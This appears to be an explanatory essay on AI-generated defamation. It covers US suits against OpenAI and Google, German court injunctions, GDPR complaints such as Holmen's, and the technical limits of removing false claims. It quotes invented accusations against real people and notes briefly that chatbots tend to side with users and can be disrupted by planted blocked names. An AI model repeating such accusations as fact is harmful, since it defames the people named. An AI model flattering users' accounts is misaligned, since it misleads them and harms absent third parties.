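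A judge can end an American civil case before trial at two main points. On a *motion to dismiss*, the judge decides whether the plaintiff's allegations, if true, would amount to a valid claim. After discovery, the judge can grant *summary judgment* if the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. Walters's case survived a motion to dismiss in January 2024, as Brown and Hummel (2024) reported in *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*, but he lost at summary judgment in May 2025.

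OpenAI won on three separate grounds (Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025)). The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as "actual facts". ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't access the internet and had given him a knowledge cutoff date that fell before the lawsuit began. He had seen OpenAI's disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up. He was also on the foundation's board, found the claim suspicious, and knew within 90 minutes that it was false.

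The second ground was fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would hallucinate. The judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake no matter how careful it had been, which is strict liability rather than negligence. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, and he had none. The judge also found him to be a public figure, since his programme drew 1.2 million listeners for each 15-minute segment, and found no actual malice. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made "industry-leading" efforts to avoid such errors, and Walters offered no evidence to rebut this.

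The third ground was damages. Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. He couldn't get punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, because he had never made the retraction request that Georgia law requires.

Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet law, thinks Walters should never have sued. He argues in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that such a weak case offers only limited guidance about when an AI company might be liable. This seems right, because the only known reader did not believe the claim and it did Walters no harm. The first ground also depends heavily on who that reader was. If ChatGPT had given the same answer to a charity about to hire Walters, and the charity had believed it, the judge would have had to consider a very different reader and a real loss.

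### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck's case has survived a motion to dismiss but has not yet gone further. He is suing over 22 statements that he says Google's AI made between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include accusations that he raped a minor, stalked a fictitious ex-wife and shot a man in the leg. Four of the statements place him at the US Capitol riot on 6 January 2021.

In July 2026 Adams allowed the case to continue under Delaware's low pleading standard, which requires only that a plaintiff's success be "reasonably conceivable". Google argued that defamation suits should have to meet a higher standard, but Adams found no Delaware case that clearly imposed one. Google also argued that Starbuck's complaint had to meet the "clear and convincing" standard. Adams answered that this standard applies to the evidence Starbuck will eventually have to present.

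Google relied on *Walters*, but that case was at a later stage than Starbuck's. The Georgia judge knew what Riehl had read and thought because Riehl's account was in evidence, whereas nobody has yet questioned the people who saw the claims about Starbuck. The states' laws may also differ. In Delaware, a plaintiff doesn't have to show that a reader believed the statement.

Adams declined to weigh Google's disclaimers for a similar reason. They weren't in the complaint, and Google asked the court to accept their contents without the usual evidence. But nobody had established what the disclaimers said at the time, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read about Starbuck saw them. A line beside the answer might affect readers differently from a clause deep in the terms of use, so it is sensible to leave the question for discovery.

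Prior notice could help Starbuck prove actual malice. He complained publicly on X in December 2023 and tagged Google's chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Starbuck sent Google two letters, on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal department received them before any of the 22 statements appeared. Adams had not seen the letters, but thought they might have identified the same false claims and reached the people responsible, who could have corrected the claims but did nothing. If Starbuck proves this, it would be evidence that Google knew the claims were false.

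The variety of the accusations could make this difficult. Someone at Google who read a letter complaining that its AI calls Starbuck a rapist wouldn't learn that the AI would later claim he had shot a man. But they might learn that it makes up crimes when people ask about him, and that they should stop it from answering, as OpenAI did with questions about Turley. It is an open question whether ignoring such a general warning is reckless toward an accusation that doesn't exist yet. The riot claim is simpler because the same accusation kept coming back.

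The chatbot's "admissions" also helped Starbuck at this stage, but he will eventually need to show that real people received the claims. His lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that it could be hard to identify the two people who had approached Starbuck about them. Adams held that Starbuck's allegations of damages were sufficient even under Tennessee law, because he described specific fears of an attack on himself or his family.

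For this motion, Google assumed that an AI's output can be defamatory. Adams therefore did not decide that question, and Google can presumably still contest it.

Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over its chatbot. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) mentions that the Meta case settled. The case therefore produced no ruling on whether Meta was liable.

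### Keene v. Google

James Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he went undercover in prison to help the FBI gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Keene's conviction was later expunged, and his memoir became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

Keene alleges that in May and June 2025, AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence without parole, in one case for murdering three women. At least some of these summaries appeared in searches for "Jimmy Keene net worth". They appear to conflate Keene with Hall, who received the life sentence. Each summary cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false claim.

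On 14 September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin, of the federal court in Chicago, let Keene sue over three of the four statements in dispute. The fourth, that Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking", was probably too close to the truth to support a claim, even though the conviction no longer stands. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes the decision at length.

Google argued that its summaries carry a notice that they "may include mistakes". Keene's lawyer ran test searches and says no such notice appeared. Durkin treated this as a factual dispute and, like Adams, left it for later.

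Google also argued that users could easily check the linked page. Durkin thought the links made matters worse, because a citation suggests that a factual statement comes from a reliable source. Readers would discover the contradiction only by opening the Wikipedia page, which the summary gives them no reason to do. This fits the experiment in which citations, even random ones, made people trust a chatbot's answers more.

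Durkin's answer to *Walters* is probably the most useful part of the decision for other plaintiffs. Riehl had chosen to use a chatbot and had received several signs that its answer was unreliable. Someone who types a name into Google is looking for information and may not be thinking about AI at all. Durkin quoted Google's description of search as a way to connect users to "relevant and reliable information". A company that promotes a product in those terms would struggle to argue that no reasonable person would believe it. This reasoning may not help someone accused in a long chatbot conversation, where the user knows that a machine is answering.

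Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he is a limited public figure who must prove actual malice, so much of the new complaint is about what Google knew. He says he complained three times in 2025 and that Google apologised. He alleges that an AI Overview on 15 June 2026 nonetheless repeated a claim from one of the 2025 summaries, that he was serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina. If he can prove this, his evidence of notice may be better than Starbuck's, because Google would have known about this particular falsehood for about a year.

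Some of the other new statements look like weaker grounds for a claim. In September 2026 a summary allegedly called Keene a "former drug-dealing kingpin". He denies ever being a kingpin, but American defamation law disregards minor inaccuracies if the substance of a statement is true, and he did plead guilty to a drug conspiracy. A July summary that called him a "drug/gun dealer" is more serious, since he says he never sold guns. The amount he wants is unclear because the complaint gives a figure of at least $2.5 million in one place and what appears to be $250 million in another.

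### Wolf River Electric v. Google

The plaintiff with the clearest losses is Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Isanti, Minnesota, which noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. According to the company's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, former customers said they had read in Google search results that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued Wolf River. The company also says the sources Google's AI cited did not support the claim.

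If these allegations are true, Wolf River avoids most of the problems in the other cases, because its customers saw the claim, believed it and acted on it. A letter served with the complaint put the damage in 2024 alone at $24.7 million, and Quinn Emanuel reports that the company is seeking more than $100 million in total. Because Wolf River isn't widely known, it will probably count as a private plaintiff. In that case it needs to prove only negligence to recover its actual losses, though it may have to prove actual malice to get punitive damages. Google could still dispute how many customers left because of the AI Overview and how many left for other reasons, such as the price of solar panels.

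Much of the case so far has been about which court should hear it. Google moved it to federal court, but in January 2026 a judge ruled that Google had acted too late and sent it back to Minnesota state court (The Volokh Conspiracy). No court seems to have ruled on Google's liability since then.

In *Battle v. Microsoft*, Jeffery Battle, a veteran who runs an aerospace education business, sued because Bing had mixed information about him with information about Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had pleaded guilty to a terrorism-related crime. In 2024 a federal court in Maryland sent the dispute to arbitration, which is private, so there has been no public ruling on the mix-up.

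| Case | Who saw the false claim | Fault to prove | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | One journalist, who did not believe it | Actual malice | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | Two people who approached him, and allegedly many others | Actual malice | Motion to dismiss denied in July 2026 |
| *Keene v. Google* | Family, friends and acquaintances, he alleges | Actual malice | Amended complaint in October 2026 |
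| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* | Customers who cancelled, the company alleges | Probably negligence | Returned to state court in January 2026 |

### How careful must an AI company be?

Volokh set out the main argument for liability in *Large Libel Models? Liability for AI Output*, an article in the Journal of Free Speech Law. He proposes two routes. The first applies after someone notifies a company that its model is making a particular false accusation. The people there then know it is false, and if they do nothing while the model repeats it, they may have actual malice. The second is for private plaintiffs with real losses, who could argue that the company designed its product negligently. If a chatbot invents a newspaper quotation, for instance, a plaintiff could argue that a reasonable company would have had the software check whether the quotation existed.

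Volokh also argues that a general warning about errors does not by itself defeat a defamation claim, since a statement can be defamatory even if readers know there is a considerable risk that it is wrong. For example, many people who hear a rumour that a colleague "may have" stolen money will avoid the colleague, even though they know the rumour could be false. Volokh's post on the subject quotes a warning that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust the models.

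Goldman points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, little is left to litigate, since every AI company can add one. He sees this as a possible consequence of *Walters*. Such a rule would be bad for an accused person who is not in the conversation, because they would have no claim even when the reader ignored the warning. Adams and Durkin have declined to apply the disclaimer defence without evidence of what readers saw, but they have not rejected it.

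The sceptics' concern about strict liability is more persuasive. Language models answer enormous numbers of questions, and some of their errors will be about people. If a company were liable for every such error, it might have to stop its chatbot from discussing named individuals, including politicians with real criminal convictions that voters ought to know about. Neither of Volokh's routes would make companies liable for every error. A company that had taken reasonable care beforehand and fixed the error promptly would have a good defence.

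Much would depend on what "reasonable care" means. Goldman observes that the judge in *Walters* gave OpenAI credit for following industry standards, although a company of OpenAI's size largely sets those standards itself. Smaller developers may find those standards harder to meet. A plaintiff with a good expert could now offer more evidence than Walters did. In tests, models differ widely in how often they guess when they should decline to answer, which is evidence that some errors are avoidable. In Keene's case, a program that compared the summary with the cited Wikipedia page might have caught the false claim of a life sentence. The plaintiff would still need to show that such a check was practical at the time and worked well enough.

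Notice can also be a weak remedy. People can't complain about an answer they have never heard of. Even after a complaint, the company has to stop a claim that may return in different words, and blocking every answer about a name also affects other people who share it. The company would also have to decide who is telling the truth, since a fraudster can complain about a true claim. Ignoring complaints is still risky for companies. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* advises them to set up a rapid process for correcting false output, because courts will probably see inaction after notice as evidence of reckless disregard. This suggests that an accused person should complain in writing, quote the exact false statement and keep proof that the company received the complaint.

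The law firm Benesch lists false light (a privacy claim for portraying someone misleadingly), negligence and product liability as possible alternatives when defamation is hard to prove. These claims may face the same difficulties, since the Supreme Court has applied free speech limits to claims other than defamation.

### Does Section 230 protect the company?

Section 230 is a 1996 federal statute that shields websites from most liability for what other people post on them. If a customer posts a false review of a restaurant, the restaurant can usually sue the customer but not the review site. Under the statute, no provider or user of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that came from someone else.

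The dispute is over whether a chatbot's answer counts as someone else's information. Volokh and Jane Bambauer, another law professor, argue that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content (Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?*). The statute denies protection to anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. ChatGPT made up an embezzlement claim against Walters that no one else had written.

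The best argument for protection is that a model builds its answers from other people's words, much as a search engine shows extracts from their pages. The argument is more convincing for some answers than for others.

- If an AI Overview accurately restates a false accusation from a forum, the accusation did come from another person. Google chose the wording, but a court might decide that it added nothing defamatory.
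- If the summary attaches one man's real convictions to another man, each fact may come from a web page, but the connection between them does not. The connection is the defamatory part, so the company's case for protection looks weak.
- If no source contains the claim, as Keene and Wolf River both allege, there seems to be nobody else who could have provided it.

The company behind a chatbot has a better argument that an accusation came from the user if the user asked for a post accusing a neighbour of theft than if the user asked only for the neighbour's background.

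If Section 230 covered invented claims, the person accused could be left with nobody to sue. The subject of a false review can at least try to find the reviewer, but a claim invented by a chatbot has no separate author to find. This is a good reason to doubt that Congress meant the statute to cover such claims, though judges would have to base their decision on its text.

No American court had decided whether Section 230 covers a search company's own AI statements, according to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*, written after a Munich court treated an AI Overview as Google's own content. The *Starbuck* ruling didn't settle the question either, because Google based its motion to dismiss on damages, publication and actual malice, not Section 230.

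### Suing the person who repeated the claim

The accused person may have a simpler case against whoever passed the chatbot's claim on. In American law, someone who repeats a defamatory statement is generally as responsible as the person who first made it. Saying that the claim came from ChatGPT is no more of a defence than saying it came from a neighbour. If Riehl had published the embezzlement story under his own name, Walters could have sued him without having to prove that a language model can defame someone.

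Publication is easier to prove when a person has emailed the claim to a board or posted it on Facebook. The court can also consider what that person knew. Here the chatbot's disclaimer helps the plaintiff, because a user who read that the answer might be wrong and sent it to someone's employer without checking looks careless. OpenAI's terms, which require users to check output before sharing it, could support the same argument.

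A defamation claim based on a user's failure to check a chatbot's accusation is much stronger for a private plaintiff than for a public figure. Under the Supreme Court's decisions, failing to investigate is not by itself reckless disregard, and a public figure generally has to show that the speaker had serious doubts about the statement. A user who sincerely believed the chatbot may therefore defeat a public figure's claim, while one who typed "Are you sure? This seems unlikely" and then posted the accusation anyway may not. The saved conversation could be valuable evidence of what the user believed.

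Other rules protect some people who repeat a false claim. Statements made in court or to a legislature, such as the academics' submission to the Australian Senate, usually have strong protection. Most states give a weaker protection, called a *qualified privilege*, to people who share information in good faith with someone who has a legitimate interest in it. A teacher who reports suspected cheating to the dean might have this protection, but would probably lose it by telling the whole class.

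Section 230 could also protect some users, because it covers a "user" as well as a provider. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had reposted someone else's article online. If a chatbot's company is the author of the chatbot's answers, a person who posts an unaltered screenshot could claim the same protection. Plaintiffs who defeat the company's Section 230 defence might therefore strengthen the defence of users who shared the chatbot's output. The protection wouldn't cover a phone call, a printed letter, or an accusation that the user added in a caption. It would also be doubtful for a user whose leading question had produced the accusation.

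An individual user may have too little money to pay damages, and an anonymous one may be hard to find. The men whom strangers on social media wrongly named as the ICE agent in Minneapolis would have had to pursue many accounts, some perhaps outside the United States. Most states also allow only one to three years to sue for defamation, and the period often starts when the statement is published, even if the person accused hasn't heard of it.

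If a landlord reads a chatbot's false claim that an applicant was convicted of arson, and rejects her without repeating the claim to anyone, the landlord has not defamed her. The only publication was the chatbot's answer to the landlord. She could sue the chatbot's company over that answer, but she would first have to find out about it.

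## What can the person accused do under European and other law?

In Germany a court can ban a false claim within weeks. Unlike a plaintiff in the United States, the person the claim is about doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Courts in Hamburg, Munich and Aachen have ordered AI companies to stop making particular false claims.

### The Munich publishers

On 20 January 2026 someone searched Google for a Munich publisher's online shop and "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam"), a word that autocomplete suggested to people who typed the shop's name. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It listed subscription traps and frequent name changes, and advised readers not to pay unjustified bills. Six days later, another summary added the claim that customers received unexpected bills for business listings or "premium packages" after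 supposed phone calls that many of them could not remember.

The AI had confused the publisher with other firms. One source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher. The publisher and a related company complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so they used its online form. Three weeks later Google asked them for more information.

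LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled mostly in the publishers' favour on 28 May. Google had relied on decisions of Germany's highest civil court, under which a search engine only has to act once someone points out an obvious violation on a page it lists. That court's main reasons were that people can't make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and that a search company can't easily check what pages say because it has no contact with the people who wrote them. The Munich judges found that neither reason applies to an AI Overview, because people can search without one and Google can compare the summary with the pages behind it.

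The court treated the summary as Google's own statement because the summary answered the question in its own words, arranged the material under its own headings, gave advice and, above all, made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The publishers could not have sued the owners of those pages over a connection that only Google's AI had made, so a ruling for Google could have left them with nobody to sue.

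Google argued that users can open the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court compared users to people who read only a newspaper's front page. A publisher is liable for a false headline that makes sense alone, even if the article inside corrects it. The judges added that an AI Overview would lose much of its usefulness if people had to check every link. The Decoder (2026) reports that Google repeated the argument after losing, saying "people can dig deeper and verify".

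The court did not accept the public's general awareness of AI errors as an excuse. It also noted that the summary contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so the court did not have to decide whether a prominent warning beside the text would help. But its reasoning suggests that a general warning would not excuse a specific false accusation.

Under German law, whoever makes a damaging factual claim has to show that it is true. Google pointed to reviews by unhappy customers, some of whom complained about poor service. The court replied that anonymous reviews don't prove the complaints in them, and that Google had made those complaints its own by turning them into new statements. The ruling therefore covers more than hallucinations. It could also discourage summaries of genuine complaints, unless they make clear that the complaints come from customers.

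### What the injunction orders

Google may not repeat eight listed claims about the publisher, or seven about the related company, as they appeared in its summaries. The banned claims include those about scams, subscription traps and name changes. Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000. The ban is not limited to Germany. The publishers did not ask for damages and get none.

The court refused to ban a claim that the publisher worked with a debt collector, because the publishers had not shown that it was false and the court didn't consider it damaging enough to make Google prove it. It also refused to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions dishonestly, because it found no such statement in the summaries. However, the last sentence of one summary, reproduced in the judgment, comes very close.

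By the time of the ruling, Google's summaries had changed, and one warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm. The court still saw a risk that the false claims would return. Google had not signed an undertaking to stop making the claims or pay a penalty, which is the usual way to remove that risk in Germany. It also couldn't guarantee that its algorithms would not produce the claims again.

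The ruling is not final. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google said it would appeal, though the article misdates the ruling to 12 June. No decision on an appeal seems to have been published by early December. Because the ruling is an interim injunction, the case can go no further than the appeal court in Munich. Germany's highest civil court could consider the question only in full proceedings.

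### Other German courts

Eight months before the Munich ruling, a Hamburg court ruled similarly on Grok, X's chatbot. In August 2025 Grok posted a list of organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. It claimed that Campact, a German campaigning group, got a high share of its money from the federal government. Campact denies getting any state money. LG Hamburg (2025) banned the claim on 23 September.

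Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* notes that xAI, Grok's developer, made no submission on whether the claim was true. The Hamburg judges held that xAI had at least adopted Grok's statements as its own by presenting them on an account it ran. They also doubted that users would discount a claim because an AI made it. Grok's posts described its statements as based on facts, which would make people take them more seriously.

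The Munich judgment is the stronger precedent, because the court heard both sides and explained why earlier decisions about search engines didn't apply. The Hamburg order is short, and nobody defended the claim. The order's reasoning fits a public post better than an answer in a private conversation. The Munich judges' reasons, such as the AI's own wording and its unsupported claims, could apply to either.

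A case in Aachen shows how the Munich approach can help a private individual. On 28 August 2026 a colleague told a doctor about a text from Google's AI Mode, a search feature that writes longer answers. It had appeared in response to his name and the word "Freistellung" (release from duties). According to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), the text attributed to him a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned another former professor. The doctor complained the same day, but Google declined to act. A lawyer's letter also failed, and the court banned the text on 24 September.

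The doctor used a sworn statement to show that the claims were false, and the judges already knew that the criminal case had been against someone else. They thought Google could easily have checked. They wrote that its own AI would have concluded that the claims were false if Google had given it the doctor's objections. This is a poor test, because a chatbot may also withdraw a true claim when someone who really was convicted objects. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich court suggested, would give much better evidence.

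On 1 June, LG Berlin II (2026) took a different view of AI answers in a trademark case. A perfume company objected to answers that pointed users to cheaper imitations of its scents, but the court did not treat the answers as Google's own commercial communication. Grünecker prefers this approach in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) and warns that holding companies responsible for every answer could make them suppress too much.

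But the Berlin court had to decide whether Google was using the trademarks to promote its own goods or services, not whether Google had falsely accused anyone. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) also points out that the answers in that case largely kept to what was in the search results, so the two rulings may be compatible. They leave it less clear how a court would treat a summary that accurately repeats someone else's false accusation.

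Companies may also have a claim under competition law. *Lawsuit against Google AI*, from heise online, reports that a Frankfurt court was open to treating false AI search answers as an unlawful obstacle to competition in some circumstances.

### Data protection and the right to correction

The Munich publishers could not use the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because it protects people rather than companies. It covers *personal data*, meaning any information about an identifiable person, including false information. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein also apply the GDPR.

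The GDPR's *accuracy principle* requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. An organisation that decides how to use such data, called a *controller*, must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Whether data is inaccurate depends on the purpose it is used for. An invented crime in a novel causes no problem if readers know it is fiction, but someone who asks a chatbot about a job applicant wants factual information.

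A company may not be able to answer a complaint just by saying that its chatbot only predicts likely text and that it warns users about errors. In 2024 a task force of European data protection authorities examined ChatGPT and concluded that such warnings are useful but not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle.

People can also demand a copy of their data, ask for corrections and, in some circumstances, have the data erased. The controller normally has a month to respond. The right to erasure has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression, so a politician can't use it to remove every mention of a real conviction.

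These rights don't require publication, so a person who discovers a false accusation by asking a chatbot about themselves can complain without finding anyone else who saw it. Having to find such a witness is a serious obstacle in defamation law. The rights may also help someone who suspects that a landlord or employer relied on a chatbot. In the EU, a rejected tenant could ask the landlord for the data he holds about her, including a saved chatbot answer. If he read the answer without saving it, the request may reveal nothing. People who use a chatbot for purely personal purposes are exempt, so a suspicious spouse would usually not have to answer such a request.

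Someone who wants a correction still has to show what is wrong. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that Google must remove a link from the results for a person's name if that person provides good evidence that a significant part of the page is manifestly inaccurate. They don't need a court judgment first. The same standard would suit many chatbot claims, since an official certificate can show, for example, that someone has no criminal record. It would be much less useful if a chatbot had called someone a liar in a private quarrel.

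### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

In 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but ChatGPT correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. Holmen feared that someone who recognised these details would believe the rest.

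In March 2025 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf. It argued that OpenAI had broken the accuracy principle, and that a small notice about possible mistakes did not change this. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output, adjust its model to stop similar errors, and pay a fine.

OpenAI said it was reviewing the complaint, which concerned a version of ChatGPT that it had since improved by adding web search. noyb acknowledged that ChatGPT no longer called Holmen a murderer, because it now looked him up online, but argued that the false information might still be inside the system. Nobody outside OpenAI could easily check this, and one new answer that omits the claim doesn't prove the information is gone.

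No regulator seems to have published a decision on the complaint by early December 2026. Such cases can move slowly. In an earlier complaint, filed in Austria in April 2024, noyb said that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI had reportedly answered that it could not correct the date, and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. Austria passed the complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base, and the Irish authority was still working on it in March 2025.

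Regulators can order corrections and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Fines don't go to the person accused, who has to sue for compensation and prove that the violation caused some damage. The German courts acted much faster, but their orders so far cover specific claims and would not require OpenAI to change how it trains its models.

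### Brian Hood and Australian law

In 2023 Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in the Australian state of Victoria, learned from members of the public that ChatGPT described him as a criminal who had gone to prison over a bribery scandal at a company owned by Australia's central bank. Hood had worked for the company, but he was the one who reported the bribes, and nobody had ever charged him. Articles about the scandal had his name next to words like "bribery" and "prison", so a model could easily get his role wrong.

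In March Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a *concerns notice*, the formal complaint that Australian law requires before a defamation suit, and gave it 28 days to fix the problem. News reports said the case could become the first defamation suit over ChatGPT. After a newer version stopped making the claim, Hood dropped the matter without suing.

He would have had some advantages over an American mayor. An Australian plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the publisher was careless, let alone that it acted with actual malice, and the publisher normally has to prove that the accusation is true. However, since 2021 plaintiffs in most of the country have had to show serious harm to their reputation. That could be difficult if only a few people saw the answer and all of them recognised the mistake.

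A court would also have to decide whether OpenAI had published the claim. In 2021 Australia's High Court held that news companies were publishers of comments that readers left on their Facebook pages. In 2022 it held that Google had not published a newspaper article by listing a link to it. A chatbot's invented conviction seems much closer to publication than a link does, since the chatbot generated the claim itself. But no Australian court seems to have ruled on this. Canadian law is also untested, because MacIsaac withdrew his suit.

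### Why a false claim is hard to remove

A clerk can remove a false conviction from a police database by finding and deleting the person's entry. A language model has no such entry because it consists of billions of numbers, called *weights*. Training on each document changes many of them slightly, and each number also affects answers about many other subjects.

Researchers can sometimes change a single fact in a model. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues found that a model's recall of some facts depended strongly on particular parts of it. By changing the weights there, they made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But Roi Cohen, Eden Biran and colleagues reported in 2023 that such edits often failed to update related facts. For someone like Hood, an edit might correct the answer to "Was Brian Hood convicted?" without changing the answer to "Who went to prison over the bribery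 scandal?"

Holmen's case was probably harder still, because there may have been no false fact to edit. No known article described him as a murderer, and the model could have generated the story from patterns in crime reports. Removing every document about Holmen from the training data would not fix that, and might even make the model more likely to guess because it would have less information about him.

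This uncertainty affects what people can demand under the GDPR. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model itself contains no personal data, so people's rights apply to its inputs and outputs but not its weights. Later that year the board of EU data protection authorities took the view that whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous depends on the model. If the Hamburg authority is right, Holmen can demand that OpenAI stop ChatGPT from producing the accusation, but not that it retrain the model.

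### What companies can do instead

Companies have several ways to stop a false claim from reaching users, but none of them works like deleting an entry.

| Remedy | How it works | What it leaves unfixed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a name | The system stops whenever the name comes up | The model can still produce the claim if the user describes the person without the name; true answers disappear too |
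| Filtering outputs | A second program looks for the false claim before the user sees the answer | Other wordings and languages can get past it |
| Adding web search | The model answers from current pages | It may find the wrong person's page, or answer without searching |
| Retraining | The company adjusts the model or trains a new one | The new model may make up something else, and copies of the old one may remain in use |

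Web search is probably the most useful of these for a claim like the one about Holmen, because a model that searches can find that no page supports the accusation. It would not have helped the Munich publishers or the Aachen doctor, whose problems came from AI search features. In those cases, a program that compared each accusation with the cited page could have caught some of the errors. The page about the other professor would still have needed a closer look, since it described a real conviction.

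A filter can be more precise than a block on a name. It could stop ChatGPT from calling Holmen a murderer but still let it answer questions about his complaint. But to run the filter, the company has to use his personal data. It must keep a record of his name and the false accusation, and it may also need his town or occupation to tell him apart from others with the same name.

Retraining could bring back the claim about Holmen, because news reports of his complaint repeat the accusation and a new model trained on them may reproduce them inaccurately.

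Blocking a name is the crudest method, and it also affects people unconnected to the claim. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and soon lifted the block. Several other names, including Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley, produced similar errors.

Many people are called David Mayer. While ChatGPT blocked the name, a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used it to sort the class list. If an employer used it to summarise job applications, an applicant with that name might have been missing from the results because the program failed on his name. Neither the pupil nor the applicant had asked for the block, and neither would have known why the program failed. Someone can also disrupt other people's work by putting a blocked name on a web page to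 stop the chatbot from summarising the page.

The block may not protect the person who wanted it. A user who gets an error for one name but not for others may suspect that the person has something to hide. The user can also ask another company's chatbot, which the block doesn't affect.

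## How should an assistant answer when asked to judge someone it cannot check?

Blocks and filters work only after someone has noticed a false claim, but an assistant can protect the person being discussed from the start by answering carefully. Suppose a tenant gives her landlord's name and asks whether he is a crook. The assistant could decline to judge him, reason from what she has told it, estimate a probability, or search for records and report what they contain. The best choice depends mostly on the question.

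### Four ways to answer

Declining works best when the landlord is a private person whom few web pages mention. A model that answers from memory is likely to guess, so the tenant loses little if it declines, and the model avoids accusing the landlord of a crime it made up. The tenant loses much more when the landlord has a real record. If he has been convicted of stealing deposits, a tenant who is about to pay him a deposit has good reason to want to know.

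A refusal can also become an accusation if the assistant declines only when its search has found something bad, because users will soon work out what a refusal means. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules for its models (OpenAI, 2025) addresses a similar problem with confidential instructions. In one example, a user asks whether the model's instructions contain a certain word. The model should refuse to answer whether or not they do, so that the refusal reveals nothing. An assistant that declines to judge private individuals would likewise have to decline for all of them, including those with spotless records.

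Reasoning from the facts the user gives suits many everyday disputes. If the tenant asks whether her landlord can charge her for a stained carpet, the assistant can answer that he probably can't if the stain was there when she moved in. This helps her without asserting that he has done anything wrong. But the answer depends on her account being accurate, and chatbots tend to take the user's side. She may also leave out the condition when she forwards the answer to a friend. Naming the fact that matters most, such as whether the check-in inventory mentions the stain, helps because she can check it and the landlord can respond to it.

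A probability can be more useful than a yes or no when researchers have tested the model on the same kind of question, as they have with detecting AI-written essays. For most accusations, the assistant knows neither how common the wrongdoing is among people like the accused nor how much the evidence should change those odds. "There is a 70% chance that he's lying" would be a guess that looks like a measurement. OpenAI told its models to avoid percentages unless the user asks for them, and to use phrases such as "I think" or "I'm not sure" instead. That seems sensible for accusations. If a user presses for a number, the model can explain that it has no basis for one.

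Searching works best for facts on the public record. The assistant should link each allegation to its source and state the allegation's exact legal status.

| Status | What has happened | What may still be unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged | Someone has made an accusation | Whether anyone has investigated it |
| Charged | The authorities have formally accused the person of a crime | Whether a court will find them guilty |
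| Convicted | A court found the person guilty, or they pleaded guilty | Whether an appeal court later overturned the conviction |
| Cleared | A court acquitted the person or overturned their conviction, or prosecutors dropped the case | Why the case ended as it did |

"Cleared" is the vaguest of these words. An acquittal means that the prosecution didn't prove its case, while a dropped charge may mean that no court examined the evidence. The assistant should therefore report what happened and when. Even a careful report could describe a different person with the same name, spread a false allegation, or help a stalker dig through someone's past.

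### What developers tell their models

The current version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules, dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that it is organised around five values. According to *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of that announcement, honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. What a chatbot tells a tenant affects the absent landlord, so both values could protect him.

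Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies closely, compared the new version with an older one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them "philosophically and practically similar". His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases. The October 2025 version is therefore a reasonable guide to specific rules, although OpenAI has since changed much of the wording.

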